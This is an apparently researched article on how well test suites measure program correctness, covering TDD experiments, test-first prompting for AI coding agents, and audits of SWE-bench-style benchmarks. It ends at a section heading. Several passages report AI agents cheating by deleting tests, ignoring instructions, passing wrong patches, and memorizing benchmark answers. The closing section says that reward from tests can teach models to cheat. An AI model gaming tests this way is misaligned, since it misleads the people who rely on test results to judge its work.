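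Switching from the partitioning suite to the ad hoc one reversed the result because it raised the average bowling program's score by 55.9 points and the average Mars Rover program's by only 21.1. Everyone had used TDD for bowling, so the 34.8-point difference moved TDD's measured effect from −12.8 to +21.9.

The same problem weakens a finding from the 2020 family of experiments, where programmers scored about 20 points higher on bowling than on Mars Rover with either method. The difference may come from the test suites rather than the exercises. The family's bowling suite had 48 tests, as did the ad hoc suite used by Dieste and colleagues, so the two may well be the same suite. With the partitioning suite, Mars Rover could have had the higher scores. The family's comparison of TDD with ITL is more reliable, except where everyone used the same method for a given exercise.

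Readers can rarely check whether a published result depends on its test suite. The follow-up examined 18 TDD experiments that measured quality by the tests a program passed, and 15 didn't report the tests. Meta-analyses that pool such experiments therefore combine scores on scales that nobody has compared. Dieste and colleagues recommend publishing the tests and the participants' code, and first trying out a suite on programs known to meet only some of the requirements. Such a trial would have revealed the partitioning suite's low marks before anyone used it.

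### Can coverage or mutation score identify a good suite?

People who can't compare two suites in this way often rely on coverage. In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested how well that works on five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They built 31,000 suites of fixed sizes, from 3 to 3,000 tests, by drawing at random from the developers' tests. For each suite, they measured coverage and the share of planted faults it detected.

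Suites with higher coverage detected far more faults, with rank correlations between 0.79 and 0.95. Much of this correlation was due to suite size, since larger suites usually cover more code and catch more faults. Among suites of the same size, the correlation was typically low to moderate. It fell to roughly zero for Joda Time, a date-handling library, but stayed between 0.46 and 0.85 for Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection hardly any better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that low coverage helps to find neglected code, but that high coverage doesn't show that a suite is good.

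Holmes later criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020), written with Chen, Gopinath and colleagues. They argue that comparing random suites of equal size is misleading because developers write tests to exercise a feature or expose a bug, and the size of the suite follows from that. Size, coverage and fault detection all rise together, so holding size fixed is bound to weaken the link between the other two.

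Chen and colleagues instead built suites for 231 real faults by selecting from the developers' tests. In some runs they added a test only if it raised coverage, and in others only if it raised the mutation score. Both methods detected more of the faults than the same number of randomly chosen tests. Until coverage could rise no further, choosing tests by coverage worked at least as well as choosing them by mutation score. After that, the mutation score could still help find useful tests, and the best strategy was to use coverage first and then mutation score.

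The researchers also removed tests from suites that detected a real fault. The suites often stopped detecting the fault when only enough tests were kept to preserve coverage, but most still detected it when enough were kept to preserve the mutation score. This is direct evidence against Beck's suggestion to delete tests that add no coverage.

Mutation score is the better measure partly because it depends on the assertions. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which uses mutation score in training a model to write unit tests, points out that coverage doesn't show whether tests meaningfully checked the code they ran. Deleting every assertion from a suite leaves its coverage unchanged, but the suite then detects only faults that make the program crash or hang.

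Planted faults are a reasonable stand-in for real ones, although most don't closely resemble them. *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) studied 357 real faults in five programs and found that suites that detected more planted faults also tended to detect the real ones, even after allowing for coverage. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults* compared 32,002 planted faults with 144 real ones and found that only about 10% of the planted faults were strongly linked to a real fault, based on which tests failed and why.

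Neither measure shows whether the program is right. The 1900 shortcut is a single line, so any test gives it full statement coverage. At least one of the four tests fails for each of the usual small changes, such as replacing 4 with 5, 1900 with 1901 or `and` with `or`. The suite therefore has a perfect mutation score, even though the program is wrong about 2100. Coverage and mutation score are both calculated from the existing code, and the error here is a missing rule.

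### Do people write better tests with TDD?

In *On the Effectiveness of Unit Tests in Test-driven Development*, Tosun, Ahmed and colleagues (2018) calculated mutation scores for the tests that the F-Secure developers wrote themselves. The median score was 84% with TDD and 62% with incremental test-last development (ITL). Mutation tools require a program that passes its own tests, so the researchers could score only 18 TDD programs and 13 ITL programs, some after minor repairs. Ten developers had scores for both methods, and among them the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04).

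The TDD tests covered more branches than the ITL tests (60% against 37% on average) but fewer methods (61% against 79%). After reading four developers' code, Tosun and colleagues suggest that people using ITL mostly tested that each method worked in the normal case, while people using TDD tested fewer methods more thoroughly.

This result has the same flaw as the F-Secure quality scores, because the exercise changed along with the method. Bowling's small, explicit rules may be easier to turn into thorough tests, and the developers had more practice at testing by then.

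Experiments without that flaw found no such advantage. In one, 14 master's students wrote the same bowling program. Tests written with TDD detected 82% of planted faults, compared with 83% for tests written after the code. Another experiment, with 22 students, found no significant difference, nor did Pancur and Ciglaric when both groups worked in equally small steps. Professionals may respond differently from students, but the F-Secure results don't establish that.

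### The case for tests as a specification

Some programmers call tests an executable specification, and tests do have three real advantages over a written description.

Tests are precise. In the library example, "20 cents a day for late books" leaves open whether a book due on Monday and returned on Tuesday counts as one day late or two. A test can settle this by checking that the fine for that book is 20 cents.

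A computer can run tests in seconds after every change, whereas a person has to read written requirements and compare them with the program, and different readers may understand them differently.

Finally, tests are harder to forget than documentation. If a programmer raises the fine to 25 cents and doesn't update the documentation, nothing alerts anyone to the error. An outdated test fails, so someone has to deal with it. That keeps the tests in agreement with the program, but not necessarily with what the library wants, since a hurried programmer can change the test to match a mistake. There is little evidence about how well this works over the years. Ghafari and colleagues found few studies of how tests and programs change together.

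Tests are precise only about the cases they contain. The four tests cover just four of the 400 years that the leap-year rule covers in one sentence about divisibility by 4, 100 and 400. People who practise TDD normally know the rule already and write the tests to check their work.

### What changes when the tests are all there is

TDD therefore provides little evidence about how well tests work as the only specification. A TDD programmer has three protections that can disappear when someone hands a finished suite to another programmer or to a coding agent.

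The person who writes the tests knows the intent behind them. Suppose the library's suite checks only that a book 5 days late costs $1 and a book 60 days late costs $10. The programmer who wrote those tests knows that $10 is the maximum, but someone who sees only the tests could write a program that charges 20 cents a day for the first 59 days and a flat $10 from then on. That program would pass the tests but charge $11 for a book 55 days late. An AI model will have learned the calendar rule in training, but not a particular library's rules, so it needs a written description or someone to ask.

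TDD programmers also revise their tests as they learn more about the problem. Beck's list of cases grows during the work, and programmers can correct a test that is wrong or too narrow. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that developers who write a test to expose a bug are as likely to strengthen an existing test as to add a new one. When work is graded against a fixed suite, mistakes in the tests go uncorrected. At F-Secure, researchers who understood the exercises could accept valid programs that an automatic grader would have failed for not fitting the tests.

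In ordinary TDD, nobody writes code to exploit gaps in the tests. A programmer who wants a working calendar has no reason to write `year != 1900` just to pass a test. The participants in the experiments couldn't see the hidden tests, and mutation tools insert faults that aren't designed to evade detection. The detection rates from these studies therefore measure how often tests catch accidental mistakes.

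If a test suite rejects 94% of wrong programs, one wrong program has a 6% chance of passing. Someone who keeps submitting new, unrelated wrong programs will need about 17 attempts on average to get one through. Someone who can see the tests can pass on the first attempt by submitting the two-year list.

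## Does test-first work help AI coding agents?

Models write better code when a person supplies tests. When a model writes its own tests, they catch more faults if it writes them from the task description without seeing the code. Nobody has otherwise shown that the order of writing tests and code makes much difference for AI models, and one strong agent solves nearly as many problems as the best agent while rarely writing a test file.

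Suppose a model writes the library's `fine_for` function but overlooks the $10 limit. What happens next depends on who writes the tests, and when:

- A person writes the tests and the model writes the code. The librarian's test expects $10 for a book 60 days late, the code returns $12, and the failure shows the model its mistake.
- The model writes tests, then code. Working out some fines from the description gives it an extra chance to notice the limit. If it misses the limit again, the tests and the code will share the mistake.
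- The model writes code, then tests for it. It may take the expected result from its own code and write a test that expects $12. The faulty program passes that test, and a correct one would fail it.

The last arrangement is risky because everything already in the conversation, including faulty code, influences what a language model writes next. The result is much like pasting a program's actual output into a test, which Beck warned against.

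### When people supply the tests

In an early study, Noble Saji Mathews and Meiyappan Nagappan (not the Nagappan who studied Microsoft's teams) tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises. The models solved more problems when they received test cases along with the description, according to *TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which cites the 2024 study.

This result concerns the information tests provide more than whether they are written before the code. A test can specify something the task description leaves open, much as a list of sub-tasks did for the students in the 2021 experiment on task descriptions.

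Researchers have less often studied what happens when people write those tests themselves as they work. *Leveraging Test Driven Development with Large Language Models* (Thorne and Sarkar, 2025) proposes an experiment in which 40 to 50 students would use ChatGPT either freely or after writing tests, but it reports no results. Much of the later work has the model write the tests, which saves people time but loses the information from outside the model. In TiCoder, a compromise that Yu and colleagues describe, the model proposes tests to clarify what the user wants.

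### When the model tests code it has already written

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured how much a model's own faulty code harms the tests it writes. They had five models attempt each task ten times, using tasks from MBPP, an extended HumanEval, and BigCodeBench, whose harder tasks use real software libraries. They discarded programs that crashed or failed more than half of the benchmark's tests. For each task, they then kept the incorrect program that failed the fewest tests.

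The models then wrote tests. A wrong program counted as caught only if a test failed on it and passed on the benchmark's correct solution. Tests written from the description alone caught about 25% of the wrong programs, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

The researchers showed the models the wrong program in two ways. They included it in a new request for tests, and they also imitated an ordinary session by inserting it as the model's own earlier answer before asking for tests. The table shows how many percentage points of fault detection each model lost compared with when it saw only the description. Every loss was statistically significant.

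| Model | Code included in the request | Code earlier in the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 |

Once a model had the code, it made little use of the description. Tests based on both caught only 1.9 points more faults than tests based on the code alone. Asking the model to summarise the code first, reason step by step or check its own tests didn't solve the problem either. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more faults with the 4,374 tests it wrote from the description alone than with the 7,789 it wrote when told to check its work.

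Coverage doesn't explain the gap, since it was similar whether or not the models had seen the code. In many cases, tests written from the description triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently than tests written with the code, yet they detected more faults. This suggests that tests written with the code often ran the right input but checked for the wrong answer, although Konstantinou and colleagues didn't examine the expected answers directly.

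Even the better tests missed three-quarters of the wrong programs. The researchers chose faults that were hard to detect, so both detection rates would probably be higher on ordinary ones. The five models are small or fairly old, and stronger models may be harder to mislead.

Konstantinou and colleagues call the description-only condition "test-driven", but the wrong programs already existed, so the tests never guided any coding. The experiment shows the value of writing tests without seeing the code. A developer could get that benefit after the code is finished by asking the model for tests in a new conversation and giving it only the description.

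### When the model writes tests first

Yu and colleagues used 224 problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems, to try to isolate the effect of writing tests first. In one prompt, they told the model to write tests before its solution. The model never ran the tests, so writing them could help only by making it reason through the problem. The table gives the percentage of attempts that were correct, with ten attempts per problem.

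| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for code | 53.1 | 45.4 | 39.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, then code | 67.4 | 67.5 | 43.0 |
| Test-first prompt without the instruction to write tests | 68.4 | 67.3 | 43.8 |
| Full test-first prompt | 70.0 | 67.9 | 44.9 |

The full prompt scored 5 to 22 points higher than the plain request, but removing its instruction to write tests lowered the score by only 0.6 to 1.7 points, or one to four problems out of 224. The scores have no margins of error, so the benefit of that instruction could be smaller or absent. The comparison also doesn't show whether any benefit came from writing the tests first or from writing them at all. In a single answer, tests written after the code couldn't have changed it.

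The full TDD-Agent system writes tests, writes the code, runs the tests, and then has up to ten rounds to revise the tests or the code. On 455 functions from eight Python projects, it passed the projects' own tests, which it couldn't see, 78% of the time with GPT-5-mini, 91% with DeepSeek and 59% with Qwen. A simpler general-purpose agent, mini-SWE-agent, passed 61%, 84% and 53% of the time with the same models.

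Part of that lead doesn't come from tests. With GPT-5-mini, even a version of TDD-Agent that wrote no tests and made no revisions scored at least 68%. Writing tests first without revision helped only a little, as did revising the code against tests that the agent couldn't change. The full system beat every reduced version by at least 6 points with GPT-5-mini, 9 with DeepSeek and 2 with Qwen. Being able to correct both tests and code therefore seems to matter more than having tests at the start. None of the reduced versions wrote its tests after the code, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of writing tests first either.

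In most of the remaining failures, the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's. Writing tests first doesn't protect against a misunderstanding that affects both the tests and the code. The tests may also be too weak. *TestSuiteBench*, a benchmark from October 2026, reports that coding agents struggle to generate strong test suites from specifications.

Feedback from tests also helps only if the model interprets it correctly. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) applied TDD to whole web applications. One model's accuracy started at 67.8% and rose by 16.8 points when the work was incremental, and by 15.5 points when TDD covered the whole project at once. Another model, Qwen3.5, didn't consistently improve. It misjudged test failures, made unnecessary repairs and used up its feedback allowance before reaching the real defects.

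Telling an agent to use TDD in existing software can do harm. *TDAD* (2026) found that a plain agent broke an average of 6.5 previously passing tests per change. Telling it to write tests first, without saying which existing tests to check, raised the breakage rate to 9.94%. The paper's remedy is a tool that maps which tests depend on which code, so that the agent can rerun the right ones. The paper promotes its own tool, but the result makes sense, since a test for a new feature doesn't protect old features.

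### Do agents need to write tests at all?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 runs by six models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues screened by human reviewers. All the models used mini-SWE-agent, whose standard prompt recommends testing edge cases but leaves the details to the model.

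| Model | Issues solved | Runs with a new test file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% |

GPT-5.2 came within three points of the top score while writing test files for only 12 of the 500 issues. It may still have tested its code in other ways. Chen and colleagues counted only new test files, not quick checks typed on the command line or runs of the project's existing tests.

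Many of the files weren't tests in the usual sense. Across the other five models, they contained about five print statements for every assertion. The agents seem to have used them largely to see what the program was doing, as a programmer does when debugging. On average, they wrote the first of the files about 40% of the way through a run.

AI writes more conventional tests in real projects. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) examined 2,232 commits with test changes and found that AI had written 16.4% of the commits that added tests. Those tests had a higher density of assertions than human-written ones and contributed similar coverage. The contrast with Chen's results is not very surprising, because developers keep committed tests, while an agent fixing a single issue can treat its test files as temporary.

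Models that write more tests may differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the prompts. They asked two models to write test files and told two others not to:

| Model | New instruction | Runs that changed as intended | Change in issues solved (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | −5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | don't write tests | 68.0% | −13 |
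| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | don't write tests | 74.6% | −9 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. GPT-5.2 solved 27 issues it had previously failed, failed 27 it had previously solved, and produced 20% more output. Without test files, Kimi read 49% less text per issue and DeepSeek read 33% less.

On these tasks, GPT-5.2 therefore seems to gain too little from test files to justify writing them. The case against test files is weaker for the two models told to stop writing them, because both then solved fewer issues, and the 95% intervals include a loss of about six percentage points. Each model also had only one run per issue under each prompt, and some of the original runs used a different version of the agent software.

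### What Kent Beck and other programmers report

Interest in TDD has revived among programmers who use agents. *Cycles of disruption in the tech industry* (Orosz, 2026) lists "TDD back in style" among the themes of a conference session with Beck and Fowler.

Beck calls AI models "genies" because they grant what people ask for, which may not be what those people wanted. *Augmented Coding*, his 2025 account of building a B+ tree (a structure for storing sorted data), describes two attempts that became so complicated that the agent stalled. On the third, he kept a list of tests in a plan file. Each time he typed "go", the agent was to write the next test and only enough code to pass it. He watched the results closely and sometimes chose the next test himself, for example by asking for keys in reverse order.

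When the agent got stuck writing the program in Rust, he had it build a Python version against the same tests, then translate that back into Rust. After about four weeks, he was happy with the program's correctness and speed but not its code quality. He had also learned to watch for repeated loops, features he hadn't requested, and signs of cheating, such as deleted tests.

An agent told to follow TDD may not do so. One reader replied to Beck that AI had often ignored the instruction until the reader made an editor extension that records the current TDD phase in a file for the agent to check.

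In *Taming the Genie*, Beck also reports that adding "code like Kent Beck" to a prompt produced better names and small, separate tests, but left the program's overall structure unchanged. The structure improved only when he specified the design he wanted. This was an informal trial on one small data structure that Beck judged himself, but it is consistent with the finding that tests of behaviour don't determine design.

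He argues mainly for small steps. In Feedforward's *Unlocking AI Development* (2026), he objects to giving an agent a complete specification at the start, because people learn what they want by using early versions. He would keep TDD's practice of writing one test at a time. Beck (2026) goes further in an October post advertising a paid course, claiming that the trustworthiness of code falls with the square of the size of a change. By that rule, doubling the size of a change would make it a quarter as trustworthy. The post contains no measurements to support this.

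### How far the human findings carry over

The weak results for test-first prompts look similar to Fucci and colleagues' finding of no clear benefit when people write tests before code, but the studies compared different things. In the human experiments that isolated order, both groups wrote tests. The LiveCodeBench comparison and Chen's prompt changes are about whether to write tests at all, which is closer to comparing TDD with a control group that skips testing.

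The harm from seeing faulty code has no close parallel in those experiments. A person who tests their own program can't forget how it works, and even developers who wrote the test first had often already planned the code, but a model can start a new conversation that doesn't include the code. Its tests can therefore be independent of the code whether it writes them before or after.

People may need TDD to keep them from skipping tests, but an agent may need only an instruction to write them. GPT-5.2's response to the new prompt suggests this, although Gemini still wrote no test file in some runs.

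Small steps could matter for agents as they may for people, but there is little evidence either way. TDD-Agent writes a whole set of tests before any code, so it doesn't follow the cycle that Beck recommends. The web-application study compared incremental TDD with TDD on the whole project, and the difference was only 1.3 points. To find out whether order matters, researchers would need to give the same agent equally small steps and equal freedom to revise, and change only whether each test comes before or after its code.

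## When AI-written code passes the tests, how often is it right?

In one audit of SWE-bench Verified, about one in nine patches (sets of code changes) that passed the tests was clearly wrong. In another study, project maintainers would have rejected close to half of the passing patches. Correct code can also fail the tests, and often does on hard benchmark tasks. The figures for SWE-bench Verified come from AI tools and models released before 2026.

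### Passing patches that behave wrongly

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch by running only the test files that human developers changed when they fixed the same issue. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran the rest of each project's tests on all 877 passing patches from three AI tools. Of these, 68 (7.8%) failed at least one test that the human fix passed, so those patches had broken something.

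The researchers then looked for faults that no existing test would reveal. Their tool, PatchDiff, finds functions that a patch affects, gives a language model both the AI's patch and the human fix, and asks it to write a test that passes on one and fails on the other. PatchDiff runs each test 20 times on both versions and keeps a test only if it always passes on one and fails at least once on the other. It found a difference in 260 patches (29.6%), and 215 of those had passed all the project's own tests.

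One of these patches was for SymPy, a mathematics library. When users turned off automatic evaluation, SymPy failed to create the point (1, 2) and gave an error about imaginary coordinates. The patch, written by the AI tool CodeStory, skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. The point (1, 2) then worked and the tests passed, but SymPy also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff caught this by trying to create one.

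A patch that behaves differently from the human fix may still be right. Wang and his co-authors inspected 77 of the 260 by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 right. They couldn't decide on the other 51, mostly because the issue didn't specify the behaviour in question. For example, one issue reported an error when users saved a figure with pickle, Python's tool for storing objects. The human fix and the AI's patch both removed the error, but only the human fix kept the figure's drawing area accessible when a user loaded the figure again. The issue didn't specify whether it should be accessible.

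If the sample is typical, about 74 of the 260 patches are wrong. PatchDiff missed another 23 that failed the project's tests, which would bring the total to 97 of 877, or 11%. That would lower the three tools' benchmark scores by about 6 points on average. Counting the undecided patches as wrong would raise the share to about 31%. Neither check finds every fault. A review of such audits, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), uses the raw counts because the 11% depends on the sample being representative. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) later used tests written specifically to expose wrong patches and rejected about a fifth of the passing patches it examined.

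Passing AI-written tests is even weaker evidence that code is correct. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment that checked models' patches against AI-generated tests and then against the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. After the models revised their patches using the generated tests, eight or nine more patches per model passed both sets, but another 13 or 14 passed only the generated tests.

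### Would the project's maintainers accept it?

A patch can behave correctly and still be rejected because it is hard to read or maintain. The best evidence on this is METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 AI-written patches much as they would review real proposals.

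The patches came from five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the oldest) to Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the newest), and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of those.

So even good human work often failed this review, perhaps because maintainers differ in taste or because they couldn't run the usual automatic checks. METR adjusts for this by counting the human acceptance rate, 68%, as 100%. It published the gap between the AI's test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate before and after this adjustment. Those figures imply that about 58 of every 100 AI attempts passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives about 34, so the adjustment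 shrinks the gap from 35 points to 24.

About 24 of 58 passing attempts, or four in ten, would not be merged. METR describes this share as roughly half. Without the adjustment, the share would be six in ten.

The adjustment is imprecise because it is based on 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, but the gap is large across the whole range.

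Maintainers gave one main reason for each rejection:

- **Core functionality.** The patch doesn't fix the issue, or it has bugs.
- **Breaks other code.** The patch fixes the issue but damages something else in the project.
- **Code quality.** The code is too long, for example, or ignores the project's standards.

Only the first two mean that the program misbehaves, so the share of rejected patches is not an error rate. The mix of reasons for rejection also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers found more of its passing patches functionally wrong. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was well below that of the Anthropic models.

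The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so a strict maintainer could account for much of the difference.

METR doesn't conclude that the models can't write acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have prevented many of the quality problems. The study also covers only one benchmark, one agent setup and no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favored the AI patches. Acceptance by maintainers seemed to improve about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the leading model of each period.

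### Tests that reject correct code

In its main analysis, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. Two OpenAI audits suggest that this assumption is often wrong for the hardest tasks.

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers screen 1,699 tasks and keep 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the solution. In 26, the tests checked behaviour that the task description didn't mention, and the other seven had miscellaneous problems.

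One task is to make a diagram tool in the Python project pylint read type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data it handles. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that gives the function any other name fails. In a SymPy task, the description covers one issue, but the tests check three because the human developers fixed all three at once.

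OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16% of all 500, still above the earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate given in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Some of the 362 tasks OpenAI didn't pick may also be faulty, because a model can pass an unfair test by luck or from memory.

The other reason for dropping the benchmark was memorization. The tasks and their solutions are public, and every model OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't ask for. The model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from a later version of the software. A strict test like this can reject a correct solution and accept one from a model that was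 trained on the answer.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports two reviews of the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged as suspicious. In one, AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both could have missed some broken tasks.

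OpenAI sorts the faults into four types, which the library program can illustrate:

| Fault | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests call `fine_for`, but the description doesn't give that name | false fail |
| Underspecified description | The tests expect the $10 limit, but the description leaves it out | false fail |
| Misleading description | The description says 25 cents a day, but the tests expect 20 | false fail |
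| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only a book 5 days late, so a program with no limit passes | false pass |

In 9.4% of all tasks, the problem the engineers chose most often was low coverage. For the agents, the figure was 4.1%. So weak tests are a minority of the faults in both reviews. But faults that make good solutions fail are easier to notice, because people tend to investigate unexpected failures and not passes.

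The tests for a single task can both reject correct code and accept faulty code. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a task from a project called flipt, whose developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". The benchmark copied their tests along with the mistake. To pass, a program has to return "false" for whether 3 is not one of 5, 3.14159 and 4, although the correct answer is "true".

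### Why the estimates of false fails differ

METR checked its assumption on a small scale. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue (3.7%) where the tests had rejected a valid patch. This is much lower than 59.4%, but the two figures measure different things.

OpenAI's reviewers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged individual patches. Many patches that fail an unfair test are also wrong for other reasons. Maintainers also expect tidy code, so a working but badly written patch wouldn't have counted as a false fail.

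The tasks also differed. OpenAI chose ones that o3 often failed, and when a strong model fails a task repeatedly, the test is more likely to be the cause than when a weak model does. METR's 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check, not from a random sample. With only 27 issues, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 19%.

If false fails are more common than METR assumed, maintainers would accept some of the patches that failed, and the 24-point gap would be smaller. The finding about passing patches wouldn't change, since it doesn't depend on how good the failed ones were.

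### Later benchmarks and newer models

OpenAI has an interest in blaming tests for its models' failures, but SWE-Bench Pro's developers found many of the same faults. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the benchmark's 731 tasks and removed 89. Not all of those 480 tasks were badly broken, since 223 needed changes only to the files that control grading. But 141 had tests that checked for requirements missing from the instructions, and 34 had tests that were too weak.

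The team corrected the instructions and kept the existing tests almost unchanged. For repairs made after the main audits, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve the task from the new instructions. One task was to list the applications on a Mac. The tests required dropping ".app" from a file name, but the instructions didn't say so, and no agent in the earlier trials had passed. After the team added this requirement to the instructions, all five systems in the comparison passed.

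On the 642 remaining tasks, 11 AI systems scored between 87.2% and 99.4%, with Claude Opus 5 scoring highest. The best models' remaining failures on the old version therefore seem to have come largely from problems with the benchmark. Although Dan and colleagues removed most of the tasks they knew had weak tests, they didn't measure how many passing patches were wrong, so the top score doesn't show that 99.4% of Claude Opus 5's patches are right.

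*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of similar tasks for training agents. Two AI models examined every assertion in the tests that a fix had to make pass. When they flagged an assertion as possibly unfair, they wrote an alternative fix that followed the description and ran the tests on it. In 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%), a test rejected such a fix.

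This finding relies on an AI's judgement that the alternative was reasonable, but another check supports it. For some of the faulty tasks, Zhang and colleagues added the missing requirement to the description and had a small model try again. On average, it solved each repaired task about two more times in eight attempts, while its results on unchanged tasks stayed the same. For one task, adding a single sentence raised its score from zero to seven out of eight.

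To measure false passes, the researchers examined 1,854 different patches that the small model had written and the tests had accepted. They counted a patch as wrong only if both AI judges said so and a script showed that it had changed behaviour that the human fix left unchanged. By that rule, 26% were wrong and another 37% were undetermined. The rule misses incomplete fixes, which would make 26% too low. But the figure could also be too high, because when two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong without knowing the verdict, one agreed with it on 10 and the other on 12. The share is higher than the 11% for SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because the model was small and people hadn't screened the tasks.

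Writing tests specially for a benchmark doesn't prevent false passes either. The start-up Datacurve found that SWE-Bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, uses checks written by hand for each task. Yet *Veritas* (2026) found that in 36 of 106 DeepSWE tasks, the reference solution still got full marks after the researchers removed one piece of it.

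Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer review with models released in 2026. The closest evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which sells a coding agent. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that maintainers of 36 projects helped write 150 tasks and set out what a patch would need for them to merge it. A patch that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and other patches earn points for quality. In June 2026 the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all the tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

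Some of the code that scored zero worked. In one task, the agent had to send every warning message through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines directly. The output was the same as if every line had gone through the function, but it would differ if someone later changed where the function sends its messages. Lu and colleagues don't give a tests-only score for the same tasks, so we can't tell from their results whether the gap between test results and maintainers' judgments has narrowed.

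Faults can also turn up after a project has accepted a patch. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests from AI agents and compared them with human ones in the same projects. The odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for the agents' changes, so if 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would. Agents and people may have worked on different kinds of task, so the difference isn't necessarily due to who wrote the code. When they were merged, the changes that later needed a fix looked much like the rest, and the clearest warning sign was the number of commits the change had taken.

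## What happens when passing tests is the reward?

A search or training run that keeps whatever passes the tests also keeps wrong programs that happen to pass. On hard tasks, these wrong programs can outnumber the right ones. Automatic bug-fixing tools had this problem years before companies trained language models on test results. Training can also teach a model to cheat, and some models that learned to cheat behaved worse on unrelated tasks.

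### Repair tools that fitted their tests

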